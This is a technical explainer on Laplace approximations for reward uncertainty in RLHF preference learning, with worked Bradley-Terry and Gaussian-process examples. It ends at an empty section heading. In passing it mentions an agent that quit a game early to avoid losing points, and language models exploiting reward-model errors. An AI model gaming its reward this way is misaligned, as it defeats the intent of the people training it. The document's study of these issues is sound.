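# Laplace approximations for reward uncertainty in preference learning, and the cost of the Hessian

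## Learning a reward from pairwise comparisons

A reward model is a function that assigns a numerical score to an option, such as a chatbot's reply or a trajectory (a stretch of a robot's behaviour). The score stands in for a person's judgement of how good the option is. Developers of language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, an algorithm fits a reward model to their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards replies that score highly. Fitting normally produces one setting of the reward model's parameters, with no indication of which other settings would have fitted the choices almost as well. The Laplace approximation, a classical way to add that indication, puts a Gaussian distribution around the best fit and takes its spread from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss.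 This is easy with a handful of parameters, but with a neural network the Hessian becomes the most computationally demanding part.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from comparisons to two groups who independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Hand-written reward functions tend to have loopholes (one agent learned to quit a game early to avoid losing points). Demonstrations avoid the need to write a reward, but they require a person who can do the task well, and the learner then struggles to outperform that person. Comparing two attempts is much easier for people than writing a reward or demonstrating the task.

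### From one comparison to a loss

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of replies from many language models. Two models are asked whether they know who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, a small older model, replies "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions change, and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator prefers GPT-4's reply. The comparison records only this choice, with no grade and no indication of whether the correct name or the warning decided it.

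The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects such choices to scores. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same title, begins from positive "strengths": A beats B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is e raised to a reward r, dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by A's strength gives

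P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that A wins, a margin of 1 means 73%, 2 means 88% and 3 means 95%.

Fitting then means looking for the rewards that make the observed answers most probable. The probability of all the answers together is a product with one factor per comparison. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each comparison contributes

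−log σ(m) = log(1 + e^−m),

where m is the reward of the chosen option minus the reward of the rejected one. This is the logistic loss. Suppose the current fit puts GPT-4's reply ahead by a margin of 2. If the annotator agrees, the loss is 0.13; if the annotator picks the other reply, it is 2.13. The pull on the margin is the gap between the answer and the prediction, 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so surprising answers move the fit most.

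Bradley-Terry assumes that the odds of people's preferences multiply, so if A beats B at three to one and B beats C at two to one, A must beat C at six to one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the model can represent a set of preferences if and only if the odds for every pair can be written as a ratio of the two items' scores. Human preferences often don't meet this condition. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be cyclic. Pukdee and colleagues show that when the condition fails, minimising the logistic loss still finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences in Kullback-Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

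Even the best-fitting rewards may predict the preferences poorly. If reply A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three, and every pair appears equally often, the best fit gives all three replies the same reward. It then predicts 50% for every pair, as if annotators had chosen at random. Forcing annotators to choose when they would sometimes call a tie can also distort the fit. According to *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024), the fitted reward differences can then end up far from the true ones.

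### What an answer reveals

The loss depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every reward leaves each margin, each predicted probability and the total loss unchanged, so the position of zero cannot be determined from any number of comparisons. In RLHF, annotators normally compare replies to the same prompt, so the rewards for each prompt can shift by a separate constant. The same thing happens whenever the comparisons don't link all the options. If nobody compares A or B with C or D, the rewards for A and B can shift by one constant and those for C and D by another without changing the loss.

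This matters when measuring uncertainty. Two reward models fitted to the same data might score a pair of replies differently, one giving 2 and 1 and the other 12 and 11. They predict exactly the same preference, yet the standard deviation of either reply's reward across the two models is about 7. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, guards against this in its two ensemble methods, which train several reward models side by side, by adding a penalty that pulls the rewards towards zero. It notes that practitioners often overlook this step. *LLM-Assisted Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) instead subtracts the average over a reference set before taking the variance. The simplest remedy is to report uncertainty for margins rather than for single rewards.

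Each answer also carries little information. It has two possible values, so it conveys at most one bit, and less if one value seemed more likely beforehand or the annotator makes random errors. Ten replies can be ranked in about 3.6 million different orders, so identifying the right order takes just under 22 bits. No procedure can guarantee finding it with fewer than 22 comparisons, even with a flawless annotator. Real annotators make errors, and a reward model has to score far more than ten replies.

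### Prior and posterior

Each answer gives so little information that many parameter settings remain plausible, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to keep track of them. In the simplest case, the reward is linear, meaning that each reply has a vector of features and its reward is their sum weighted by w. The margin is then w·x, where x is one reply's features minus the other's, and the fit becomes an ordinary logistic regression on x. In a language model, the network itself produces the features; Liu and colleagues report 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B.

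This example uses two hand-made features. The first is 1 if a reply names the current president and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the reply warns that the answer may be out of date and 0 otherwise. GPT-4's reply scores (1, 1) and Flan-T5's scores (0, 0), so the difference is x = (1, 1) and the margin is w₁ + w₂.

Before any answers arrive, a prior distribution says which weights are plausible. The usual choice is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/λ for each weight, independently. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the answers and divides by a constant:

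p(w | answers) = p(answers | w) · p(w) / p(answers) ∝ exp(−λ‖w‖²/2) · ∏ σ(w·xᵢ),

with each xᵢ taken as chosen minus rejected. The result is the posterior. Its negative logarithm, up to a constant, is the total logistic loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², the penalty that engineers already add to prevent overfitting. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* makes the same identification: a penalised fit is the peak of a posterior, the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. There is a small trap in the bookkeeping. Code that averages the loss over n comparisons, and leaves the penalty at (λ/2)‖w‖², has in effect assumed a prior n times as tight.

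In the example, with λ = 1 and only the PRISM answer as data, the posterior is proportional to exp(−(w₁² + w₂²)/2) · σ(w₁ + w₂). The prior gave the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) the same density, but after the answer the first pair is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable as the second. The pairs (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) are still equally probable. The answer is evidence that the sum of the weights is positive, but it gives no information about their difference, so it leaves open the earlier question of whether the name or the warning mattered.

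The posterior is not a known distribution with a formula for its mean and variance. It would be Gaussian if the logistic loss were a quadratic function of the weights, because adding the prior's quadratic would give another quadratic. But the logistic loss flattens towards zero when the margin is large and positive, and approaches a straight line when the margin is large and negative. Each comparison multiplies the posterior by another logistic factor, and the product does not simplify. The constant p(answers) is an integral over all possible weights with no general formula, and computing it on a grid is practical only for a few weights. A grid with 20 points per weight needs 400 evaluations for two weights, but 20 to the power 512 for the final layer of about 512 weights to which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and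 Formentin, 2025) applies its method.

For a linear reward, the penalised loss is convex, so the posterior has a single peak that standard optimisers find quickly. This makes it attractive to use the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian at that peak. If the reward is a neural network, the loss may not be convex and the posterior may have several peaks.

### Two ways to predict 50%

In a new pair of replies, one gives the right name with no warning and the other gives the wrong name with a warning. The feature difference is (1, −1), so the margin is w₁ − w₂. After the PRISM answer alone, the predicted probability is exactly 50%, because the data contains no information about w₁ − w₂.

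Suppose instead that annotators had also answered 1,000 questions about pairs just like this one, and had split 500 to 500. The prediction is again 50%, but the posterior standard deviation of the margin is about 0.06, compared with 1.41 without those answers.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the reward that more comparisons would reduce. Label noise, often called "aleatoric uncertainty" in the literature, is the randomness in answers that would remain even if the reward were known. *RewardUQ* describes two standard ways to separate them. The first splits the variance of an answer into the variance of the win probability p across the posterior, which is the epistemic part, and the average of p(1 − p), which is the noise. The second splits the entropy of an answer, its unpredictability in bits, into the information the answer would give about the parameters, which is the epistemic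 part, and the average entropy that would remain if the parameters were known, which is the noise.

| Evidence on this kind of pair | Predicted win probability | Variance from epistemic uncertainty | Variance from label noise | Information in the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.068 | 0.182 | 0.22 bits |
| 1,000 answers, evenly split | 50% | 0.0002 | 0.2498 | under 0.001 bits |

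The next answer would therefore provide several hundred times as much information in the first row as in the second, but still only about a fifth of a bit. Most of the variance in the first row is also label noise, because under the prior, margins are likely to be modest, which makes answers noisy. A wider prior would reduce the share of variance that comes from label noise.

Neither the predicted probability nor its sensitivity to the margin distinguishes these rows. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) points out that the slope of the logistic function peaks at 0.25 when the margin is zero and approaches zero as the predicted probability nears 0 or 1. Both pairs have a margin of zero, so the slope is 0.25 for both. Some methods use the fitted margin as their measure of uncertainty, and they would send annotators back to the settled tie even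 after 1,000 answers.

What counts as noise depends on the model, though. *RewardUQ* makes the common assumption that each reply has one fixed reward and that all the randomness comes from the annotator's answer. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) instead learns a distribution of rewards for each reply, so the reward itself reflects inconsistent labels. Some apparent noise may also be disagreement between people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the annotations but is missing from the reward model's input. A 500–500 split could come from a thousand indifferent annotators, or from one camp that insists on the right name and another that cares more about the warning. The Bradley-Terry fit is identical in both cases. More answers of the same kind would not distinguish them, but a record of who gave each answer might.

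### The query loop

Some developers use reward uncertainty when training the language model. They subtract a penalty from uncertain reward scores, or discard those samples, so that the language model gains less from exploiting errors in the reward. Others add a bonus for uncertain options to encourage exploration.

The remaining use is choosing what to ask. The procedure is a loop:

1. Fit the reward model to the comparisons collected so far.
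2. Estimate the uncertainty that remains.
3. Score the candidate comparisons with an acquisition function, a rule for how useful each answer would be, and choose the best.
4. Put that comparison to the annotator.
5. Add the answer to the data, update the posterior and go round again.

In robotics the candidates are pairs of trajectories. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) represents the posterior by a set of sampled reward weights, and the robot asks about the pair whose answer should reveal most about those weights. For language models the candidates are pairs of replies, and Cercola and colleagues run the loop with a Laplace approximation in step 2. They present it as an improvement on a method from the early days of RLHF, which trained several reward models and asked about the pairs on which their predictions differed most. They note that this earlier method made results worse on some tasks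 in its inventors' own experiments.

The loop uses extra computation to save annotators' time. Annotators are slow and cost money, and each answer gives at most one bit of information, so choosing questions well can save a lot of labelling. But choosing well requires re-estimating the uncertainty as answers come in. With a Laplace approximation, this takes more computation each round because, as Cercola and colleagues observe, computing the Hessian requires a full pass over a growing dataset. Picking pairs at random avoids this computation, so the loop is worth running only when the labelling it saves would have cost more than the computation.

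## Computing the Laplace posterior for a linear reward

For a linear reward, the Laplace approximation needs only the weights at the posterior's peak and the curvature of the loss there. The two-feature example is small enough that we can work through it by hand and calculate the exact posterior by computer to see how good the approximation is.

This section uses three new comparisons. In each pair, either both replies include a warning or neither does, and only one reply correctly names the current president. The annotator chooses that reply all three times, so each comparison has the feature difference x = (1, 0), again chosen minus rejected. The prior precision λ is 1. The PRISM comparison has x = (1, 1), which would make the two weights correlated in the posterior, so it is left out until later.

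### Finding the peak

The MAP estimate minimises the negative log posterior,

L(w) = ∑ log(1 + e^−mᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where mᵢ = w·xᵢ is the margin of comparison i. The gradient of L is

g = λw − ∑ (1 − σ(mᵢ)) xᵢ.

Each comparison pulls the weights in the direction of its feature difference, more strongly when the current weights give the observed answer a low probability. The prior pulls the weights back towards zero. These pulls balance at the MAP estimate, but w appears both inside and outside σ, so the resulting equation has no closed-form solution.

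Newton's method finds it in a few steps. At the current guess, it replaces L with the quadratic that has the same value, slope and curvature, and jumps to the bottom of that quadratic:

w_new = w − H⁻¹g.

Here are the steps for w₁, starting from zero:

| w₁ | Predicted win probability | Slope of L | Curvature of L | Next w₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −1.5 | 1.750 | 0.857 |
| 0.857 | 0.702 | −0.037 | 1.628 | 0.880 |
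| 0.880 | 0.707 | −0.0001 | 1.622 | 0.880 |

At w = 0, each of the three answers has a predicted probability of 50%, so the gradient for w₁ is 1.5. Dividing by the curvature gives a first step to w₁ = 0.857, which is already close to the maximum. The second step reaches 0.880, and further steps change only the fifth decimal place. The second feature doesn't vary within any pair, so w₂ stays at zero.

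Gradient descent would reach the same point more slowly. Newton's method also computes H, which the Laplace approximation needs next. A full Newton step can overshoot when the starting guess is poor, so practical code shortens any step that increases the loss.

### Reading off the Gaussian

Write ŵ for the MAP estimate. The second-order Taylor expansion of L around ŵ is

L(w) ≈ L(ŵ) + g·(w − ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ).

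The gradient is zero at the minimum, so the middle term disappears. The posterior is proportional to e^−L, and L(ŵ) is a constant, which leaves

p(w | answers) ≈ constant × exp(−½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)).

This is a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹.

Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the expansion around a peak in 1774 to approximate integrals. His memoir was also the first widely read account of reasoning from observed events back to their causes, and Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, calls it arguably the most influential article in mathematical statistics before 1800. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, brought the method to neural networks and put error bars on a network's weights and outputs. The Hessian of a network is much harder to compute than that of a linear reward.

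For a linear reward, the Hessian follows from differentiating the gradient once more. The prior's term λw contributes λI, where I is the identity matrix. In each comparison's term only σ(mᵢ) depends on w. The derivative of σ(m) is σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), and the chain rule brings in a second copy of xᵢ, so

H = λI + ∑ cᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, with cᵢ = σ(mᵢ)(1 − σ(mᵢ)).

The matrix xᵢxᵢᵀ contains every product of two entries of xᵢ. For x = (1, 0) it has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. At the MAP estimate, the predicted win probability is 0.707, so c = 0.707 × 0.293 = 0.207. Three such comparisons give

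H = diag(1 + 3 × 0.207, 1) = diag(1.622, 1).

Inverting a diagonal matrix means inverting each entry, so the posterior variance is 0.617 for w₁, the weight on the correct name, and 1 for w₂, the weight on the warning. The three answers reduced the variance of w₁ by 38% from its prior value and left the variance of w₂ unchanged.

Stanford's *Action*, a chapter of *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, gives the same procedure with λ = 1 for yes-or-no responses to single items, so the item's feature vector replaces the feature difference. *RewardUQ* uses the pairwise version for a linear layer on top of a language model. Its formulas average the loss when fitting the weights but sum over comparisons in H, so λ in H should be n times larger, because of the averaging problem described earlier.

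### What each comparison adds

The weight cᵢ is the variance of the answer, coded as 0 or 1, under the fitted model. It is largest for a tie, at 1/4, and falls to 0.197 at a margin of 1, 0.045 at 3, and 0.007 at 5. One comparison between tied replies adds as much curvature as about 38 comparisons with the same feature difference at a margin of 5.

A nearly certain answer is almost equally likely under quite different weights, so observing it does almost nothing to distinguish them. For example, a margin of 5 gives a win probability of 99.3%, and a margin of 6 gives 99.8%. Near a tie, changing the margin from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 50% to 73%, so a few answers begin to distinguish the two margins.

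The value of cᵢ does not depend on which reply the annotator chose. Swapping the chosen and rejected replies flips the signs of mᵢ and xᵢ, which leaves cᵢ and xᵢxᵢᵀ unchanged. A surprising choice moves the MAP estimate much further than an expected one, but both add the same curvature at any given weights.

H is also positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction. For any nonzero direction u,

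uᵀHu = λ‖u‖² + ∑ cᵢ (u·xᵢ)².

The first term is positive and the others cannot be negative. This holds at every w, so L has only one minimum and H is always invertible. It also means that no weight's Laplace variance can exceed its prior variance, 1/λ. Stanford warns readers to check that a posterior has a single peak before approximating it with a Gaussian, and the formula above shows that it does for a linear reward with a Gaussian prior.

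This calculation depends on the prior. With λ = 0, the example's Hessian has a zero in its bottom right corner and no inverse, because the data contain no information about w₂. Liu and colleagues point out more generally that comparisons identify only the directions of the weights that change reward differences. In all other directions, the finite variance comes entirely from the prior. The calculation also needs the prior for w₁, because the correct name won every time. Without a prior, the loss would keep falling as w₁ grew, and there would be no peak to expand around.

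### From weights to margins

For a new pair with feature difference x, the margin is w·x. If the weights are Gaussian, then so is the margin, with mean ŵ·x and variance

v = xᵀH⁻¹x.

For another pair with x = (1, 0), the margin has mean 0.880 and variance 0.617. For the PRISM pair, with x = (1, 1), the warning leaves the mean at 0.880 but raises the variance to 0.617 + 1 = 1.617.

The variances add so simply only because this H is diagonal. If the PRISM answer were the sole data instead, both weights would have a MAP estimate of 0.337, and the Hessian and covariance would be

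H = [1.224, 0.224; 0.224, 1.224] and H⁻¹ = [0.846, −0.155; −0.155, 0.846],

with a semicolon between the rows. The negative covariance reflects the ambiguity of that one answer: if the name counted for a lot, the warning could have counted for less. The variance of w₁ + w₂ comes to 1.38, down from 2 under the prior, while the variance of w₁ − w₂ is still 2. Keeping just the two diagonal variances would give 1.69 for both margins. That overstates the uncertainty about the sum, which the answer did inform, and understates the uncertainty about the difference, which it didn't.

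The formula also yields the standard deviation of 0.06 given earlier for a pair on which a thousand answers split evenly. Each answer has x = (1, −1) and c = 0.25, so the thousand answers together add 250 to the precision of the pair's margin. The margin's prior variance is 2, so its prior precision is 1/2. The posterior variance is therefore 1/250.5, or about 0.004, and its square root is about 0.06.

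*RewardUQ* instead computes a standard deviation for each reply's own reward, √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where z is that reply's feature vector. To bound the win probability, it compares the highest plausible reward of one reply with the lowest plausible reward of the other. Suppose both replies include the warning and only one has the correct name, so their features are (1, 1) and (0, 1). After the three comparisons, the rewards have standard deviations of 1.27 and 1. Taking one standard deviation either side of each mean reward gives win probabilities from 20% to 96%. But the warning contributes the same unknown amount to both rewards and cancels from the margin, whose standard deviation is only 0.785. One standard deviation either side of the mean margin gives 52% to 84%. *RewardUQ* uses separate bounds so that the same procedure also works for methods that report a separate uncertainty for each reply.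 A Laplace posterior already provides the covariance, and ignoring it makes the interval much too wide here.

### Averaging the win probability

The MAP estimate puts the win probability for x = (1, 0) at σ(0.880) = 0.707. This treats the margin as known. The posterior allows for many margins, and the right prediction averages the win probability over them:

P(win) = ∫ σ(m) N(m; ŵ·x, v) dm.

The average win probability differs from the win probability at the average margin because the logistic curve bends. Raising the margin from 0.9 to 1.9 increases the win probability by 16 percentage points, while lowering the margin from 0.9 to −0.1 reduces the probability by 24. Uncertainty about the margin therefore brings the prediction closer to 50%.

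The integral has no closed form. MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, argued that a classifier should output this average, proposed a simple approximation to it, and reported better performance as a result. He called the adjustment "moderation". The formula in common use is

P(win) ≈ σ(ŵ·x / √(1 + πv/8)).

The approximation comes from replacing the logistic curve with the cumulative Gaussian curve Φ(m√(π/8)), which has the same slope of 1/4 at zero and nearly the same shape elsewhere. Unlike the logistic curve, this curve has an exact formula for its average over a Gaussian margin. Averaging divides the mean margin by √(1 + πv/8), and the last step is to change back to the logistic curve.

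For x = (1, 0), the divisor is √(1 + 0.242) = 1.115, which reduces the margin from 0.880 to 0.789 and the win probability from 0.707 to 0.688. The PRISM pair has the same mean margin but a larger variance, so its divisor is 1.279 and its averaged win probability is 0.666. A reward model that kept only the MAP estimate would give both pairs a win probability of 0.707.

The divisor is always positive, so averaging cannot change which reply is more likely to be preferred. It doesn't help a developer who only wants to rank replies, but it matters when someone uses the probability itself, for example to decide whether a prediction is reliable enough to act on.

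### The exact posterior for comparison

With three comparisons that involve only w₁, the exact posterior is the product of a density for w₁ and the untouched prior for w₂. The Laplace approximation is exactly right about w₂, and one-dimensional numerical integration is enough to check it for w₁:

| | Laplace | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of w₁ | 0.880 | 0.923 |
| Standard deviation of w₁ | 0.785 | 0.800 |
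| Probability that w₁ is below 0 | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| Probability that w₁ is above 2.5 | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Averaged win probability for x = (1, 0) | 0.688 | 0.692 |

This is a good fit, given that the data are three unanimous answers. The error in the mean is about a twentieth of a standard deviation, and the averaged win probability is closer to the exact figure than the MAP estimate's 0.707.

The remaining errors reflect skew in the exact posterior. It has more probability far to the right than the Gaussian and less on the left, so its mean lies to the right of its peak. The Gaussian has the peak's curvature everywhere, but the curvature of L falls from 1.62 at the peak to 1.21 at w₁ = 2.5, because the three answers are nearly certain at large weights and hardly constrain w₁ there. The exact density therefore falls more slowly than the Gaussian on the right. Towards zero the curvature rises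 to 1.75, and the exact density falls faster than the Gaussian.

The third derivative of L measures how quickly the curvature changes. For a single weight it is

L‴ = ∑ cᵢ(1 − 2σ(mᵢ)) xᵢ³,

which is −0.257 in the example. The first correction to the mean is −L‴/(2H²), with H here standing for the curvature in w₁. This equals 0.049 and moves the estimate from 0.880 to 0.929, close to the exact 0.923. *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (2023) works out corrections for the skew and the mean in logistic regression with many weights, under flat or Gaussian priors. In its numerical tests, correcting for skew improved estimates of the posterior mean and of the probability that the weights lie in a given region.

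### When the skew matters

A weaker prior makes the fit much worse. The next table repeats the calculation with λ = 0.1 (a prior variance of 10), and then adds one comparison in which the annotator preferred the wrong name. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and 2 for an exponential one.

| Answers | λ | Mean: Laplace | Mean: exact | Standard deviation: Laplace | Standard deviation: exact | Exact skewness |
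|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 wins | 1 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 3 wins | 0.1 | 2.43 | 3.17 | 1.76 | 1.95 | 0.64 |
| 3 wins, 1 loss | 0.1 | 0.97 | 1.21 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.45 |

In the second row, three wins show that w₁ is probably positive but put almost no upper limit on it, because any large value predicts the answers well. The limit has to come from the prior, which is weak and allows very large values. The Gaussian lacks the resulting long right tail and puts too much probability on the left. It gives an 8.4% chance that w₁ is negative, when the exact chance is 2.5%.

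Averaging over the Laplace posterior then gives a less accurate win probability than the MAP estimate. For x = (1, 0), the exact averaged probability is 0.894, the MAP estimate gives 0.919, and the moderated Laplace estimate gives 0.837. The error comes from the Gaussian approximation rather than MacKay's formula, since numerical integration over the same Gaussian also gives 0.837. Stanford says that the Laplace approximation works well for logistic likelihoods so long as the posterior has a single peak. This posterior has a single peak and the approximation is still poor, so the check is worth making but isn't sufficient.

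One dissenting answer lowers the gap between the Laplace mean and the exact mean from 0.74 to 0.24. Large weights now make that answer very improbable, so the data limit w₁ from above as well as from below. The dissenting answer also moves the peak closer to a tie, where every answer adds more curvature. The curvature at the peak rises from 0.32 to 0.90, which narrows the posterior and makes changes in curvature matter less. If the six answers had split evenly, the posterior would be exactly symmetric.

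This can happen even when annotators make no mistakes. If the correct name competes with something else that people value, such as a much clearer explanation, annotators will sometimes choose the response without the correct name, which limits its weight in the same way. Such pairs also tend to have smaller margins, so each adds more curvature. More mixed data of any kind also helps. With 30 wins and 10 losses at λ = 0.1, the standard deviation falls to about 0.36 and the gap in the mean to about 0.03. The loss is close to quadratic over such a narrow range.

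Choosing λ automatically can make the problem worse. The Laplace approximation also estimates p(answers), the constant in Bayes' rule that is otherwise hard to compute. MacKay used this constant, called the "evidence", to choose the strength of the penalty on a network's weights. In the example with λ = 1, the estimate is 0.188 and the exact value is 0.190. With λ = 0.1, they are 0.321 and 0.335. The weaker prior makes the three wins more probable, and the exact value keeps rising towards 1/2 as λ falls to zero. A developer who chose λ this way after a few unanimous answers would be led towards weak priors, for which the Gaussian fits worst. With larger and more mixed data, the evidence peaks at a sensible value of λ.

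### Many weights

The usual theoretical argument for the Gaussian, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, is weaker for real reward models, which have thousands of features. Under the theorem, the posterior of a regular model with a fixed number of parameters approaches a Gaussian as observations accumulate. With n observations, the error of the Gaussian shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data (Durante, Pozza and Szabo, 2023, *Skewed Bernstein-von Mises theorem and skew-modal approximations*).

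Durante and colleagues also report two clinical datasets on which the Gaussian gives a noticeably wrong posterior mean. One has 27 observations and 3 parameters. The other has 333 observations but roughly 130 parameters, so even hundreds of observations were too few for the Gaussian to be accurate. They attribute the errors in both mainly to skew.

Their remedy multiplies the Gaussian density by a factor between 0 and 2. The factor is twice a cumulative distribution function, evaluated at a cubic function of the distance from the MAP estimate, with the third derivatives as coefficients. In the running example, this raises the density to the right of 0.880 and lowers it by the same proportion to the left. The result is still a proper density and is easy to sample from. Its error shrinks like 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. For a linear reward, the cubic takes little computation to evaluate.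 It is a sum over comparisons of cᵢ(1 − 2σ(mᵢ)) times the cube of the change in that comparison's margin, so it can be computed without storing every third derivative.

Their guarantee for growing models requires the number of parameters to be much smaller than the cube root of the number of observations, again up to logarithmic factors. For the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, that means far more than 69 billion comparisons, while *RewardUQ*'s largest training set has about 273,000. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the Gaussian may still be good when it fails. Some studies of the ordinary Laplace approximation replace the raw number of parameters with an "effective dimension", which is smaller under a strong prior because the data have fewer directions to determine. In directions where the compared responses never differ, the posterior is the Gaussian prior, as it was for w₂.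 The approximation is doubtful in directions with a few one-sided answers and a weak prior, and a reward model with thousands of features can easily have many of these.

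## Gaussian-process rewards, whose cost grows with the number of comparisons

With a linear reward, someone has to choose the features in advance, and more of a feature is either always better or always worse. Suppose annotators compare replies that all name the correct president and differ only in the length of the warning. They prefer a one-sentence warning to both no warning and a three-sentence warning. If the only feature is the number of sentences in the warning, no weight fits both preferences. A positive weight predicts that three sentences beat one, and a negative weight predicts that no warning beats one sentence. Adding the squared length as a second feature would solve this, but someone would first have to notice that it was needed.

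A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the rewards of any finite set of options are jointly Gaussian. In *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Chu and Ghahramani (2005) showed how to learn a reward function from comparisons, using a Laplace approximation to the posterior. Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026) write in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* that most methods that optimise by asking for comparisons still build on this model.

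### A prior over reward functions

The prior has mean zero, and its covariance comes from a kernel, a function k(z, z′) that is large when options z and z′ should have similar rewards. Chu and Ghahramani's basic example is

k(z, z′) = exp(−κ‖z − z′‖²/2),

where κ sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Someone still has to choose the measurements in z, but the reward can be any smooth function of them. If z is the number of sentences in the warning and κ = 1, every reward has a prior variance of 1. The prior correlation is 0.61 between no warning and one sentence, 0.14 between one sentence and three, and 0.01 between none and three.

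The linear reward is a special case of a Gaussian-process reward. If each weight has prior variance 1/λ, the rewards of two options have covariance z·z′/λ, which is a kernel.

For the annotator, Chu and Ghahramani start with someone who always picks the option with the higher reward, and then add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to both rewards. The difference between the two noise terms has variance 2s², so

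P(A beats B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / (√2 s)),

where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian curve. This is the probit likelihood, and it takes the place of the Bradley-Terry model's logistic function. The example below uses s² = 1/2, which makes the win probability simply Φ(margin).

This model still assigns each option a single reward, so, like Bradley-Terry, it can't represent cyclic preferences. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* drops that assumption and proposes a more general process that allows cycles.

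### The Laplace steps

The unknowns are now the rewards f of the n options that appear in the comparisons. In the example n = 3, for warnings of zero, one and three sentences. The negative log posterior is

L(f) = −∑ log Φ(mᵢ) + ½ fᵀK⁻¹f,

where mᵢ is the chosen option's reward minus the rejected one's, and K is the n × n matrix of kernel values. Chu and Ghahramani prove that L is convex, so Newton's method can find the peak as before.

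At the peak, f̂ = Kβ. Each comparison adds φ(m)/Φ(m), where φ is the Gaussian density, to the chosen option's entry in β and subtracts the same amount from the rejected option's entry. In the example, this amount is 0.51 for the comparison against no warning and 0.37 for the comparison against three sentences. Multiplying by K spreads these effects to similar options, giving rewards of 0.02 for no warning, 0.52 for one sentence and −0.26 for three.

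To write the curvature, let aᵢ be a vector with +1 for the chosen option, −1 for the rejected option and 0 everywhere else. Then

H = K⁻¹ + C, with C = ∑ cᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ.

This has the same form as the Hessian of a linear reward, with K⁻¹ in place of λI and aᵢ in place of the feature difference. The two comparisons have c = 0.51 and c = 0.43, which gives

C = [0.51, −0.51, 0; −0.51, 0.95, −0.43; 0, −0.43, 0.43].

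The negative entries couple the two options in each compared pair, because the answer depends only on the difference between their rewards. The entries for the pair that nobody compared are zero. Each row sums to zero, apart from rounding, because adding a constant to all three rewards doesn't change the differences between them.

Unlike the logistic weights, the probit weights depend on which option the annotator chose. The formula is cᵢ = ρ² + mᵢρ, with ρ = φ(mᵢ)/Φ(mᵢ). If the rewards differ by 1, the expected answer adds a curvature of 0.37 and the surprising answer adds 0.80.

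The posterior covariance is H⁻¹. In the example, it lowers the variance of the margin between one sentence and none from 0.79 to 0.55.

The last step is prediction. A new option z* was not in any comparison, but its kernel values with the compared options, collected in a vector k*, connect it to them:

mean = k*ᵀβ and variance = k(z*, z*) − k*ᵀ(I + CK)⁻¹C k*.

Chu and Ghahramani write the variance with C⁻¹, which doesn't exist here because the rows of C sum to zero. Code that follows their version has to add a small constant to C's diagonal before inverting it. The same formula gives the covariance between two options, and from that the variance v of their margin. The win probability is then Φ(mean margin / √(2s² + v)). This is the exact average over a Gaussian margin, so the probit model doesn't need MacKay's approximation.

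| Sentences in the warning | Mean reward | Chance that one sentence beats it | Standard deviation of that margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 66% | 0.74 |
| 2 (never compared) | 0.24 | 59% | 0.77 |
| 3 | −0.26 | 71% | 0.99 |
| 10 (never compared) | 0.00 | 62% | 1.33 |

The prediction for two sentences is a sensible compromise between its neighbours. But the model gives ten sentences a higher mean reward than three, even though annotators who disliked three would probably dislike ten even more. This happens because ten sentences are so far from the data that the reward returns to its prior mean of zero. Only the larger standard deviation indicates the problem, so anyone who uses the mean reward alone would miss it.

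Chu and Ghahramani choose the kernel's κ and the noise level s by maximising the Laplace estimate of p(answers), as MacKay did for the penalty on a network's weights.

### Why the cost is cubic

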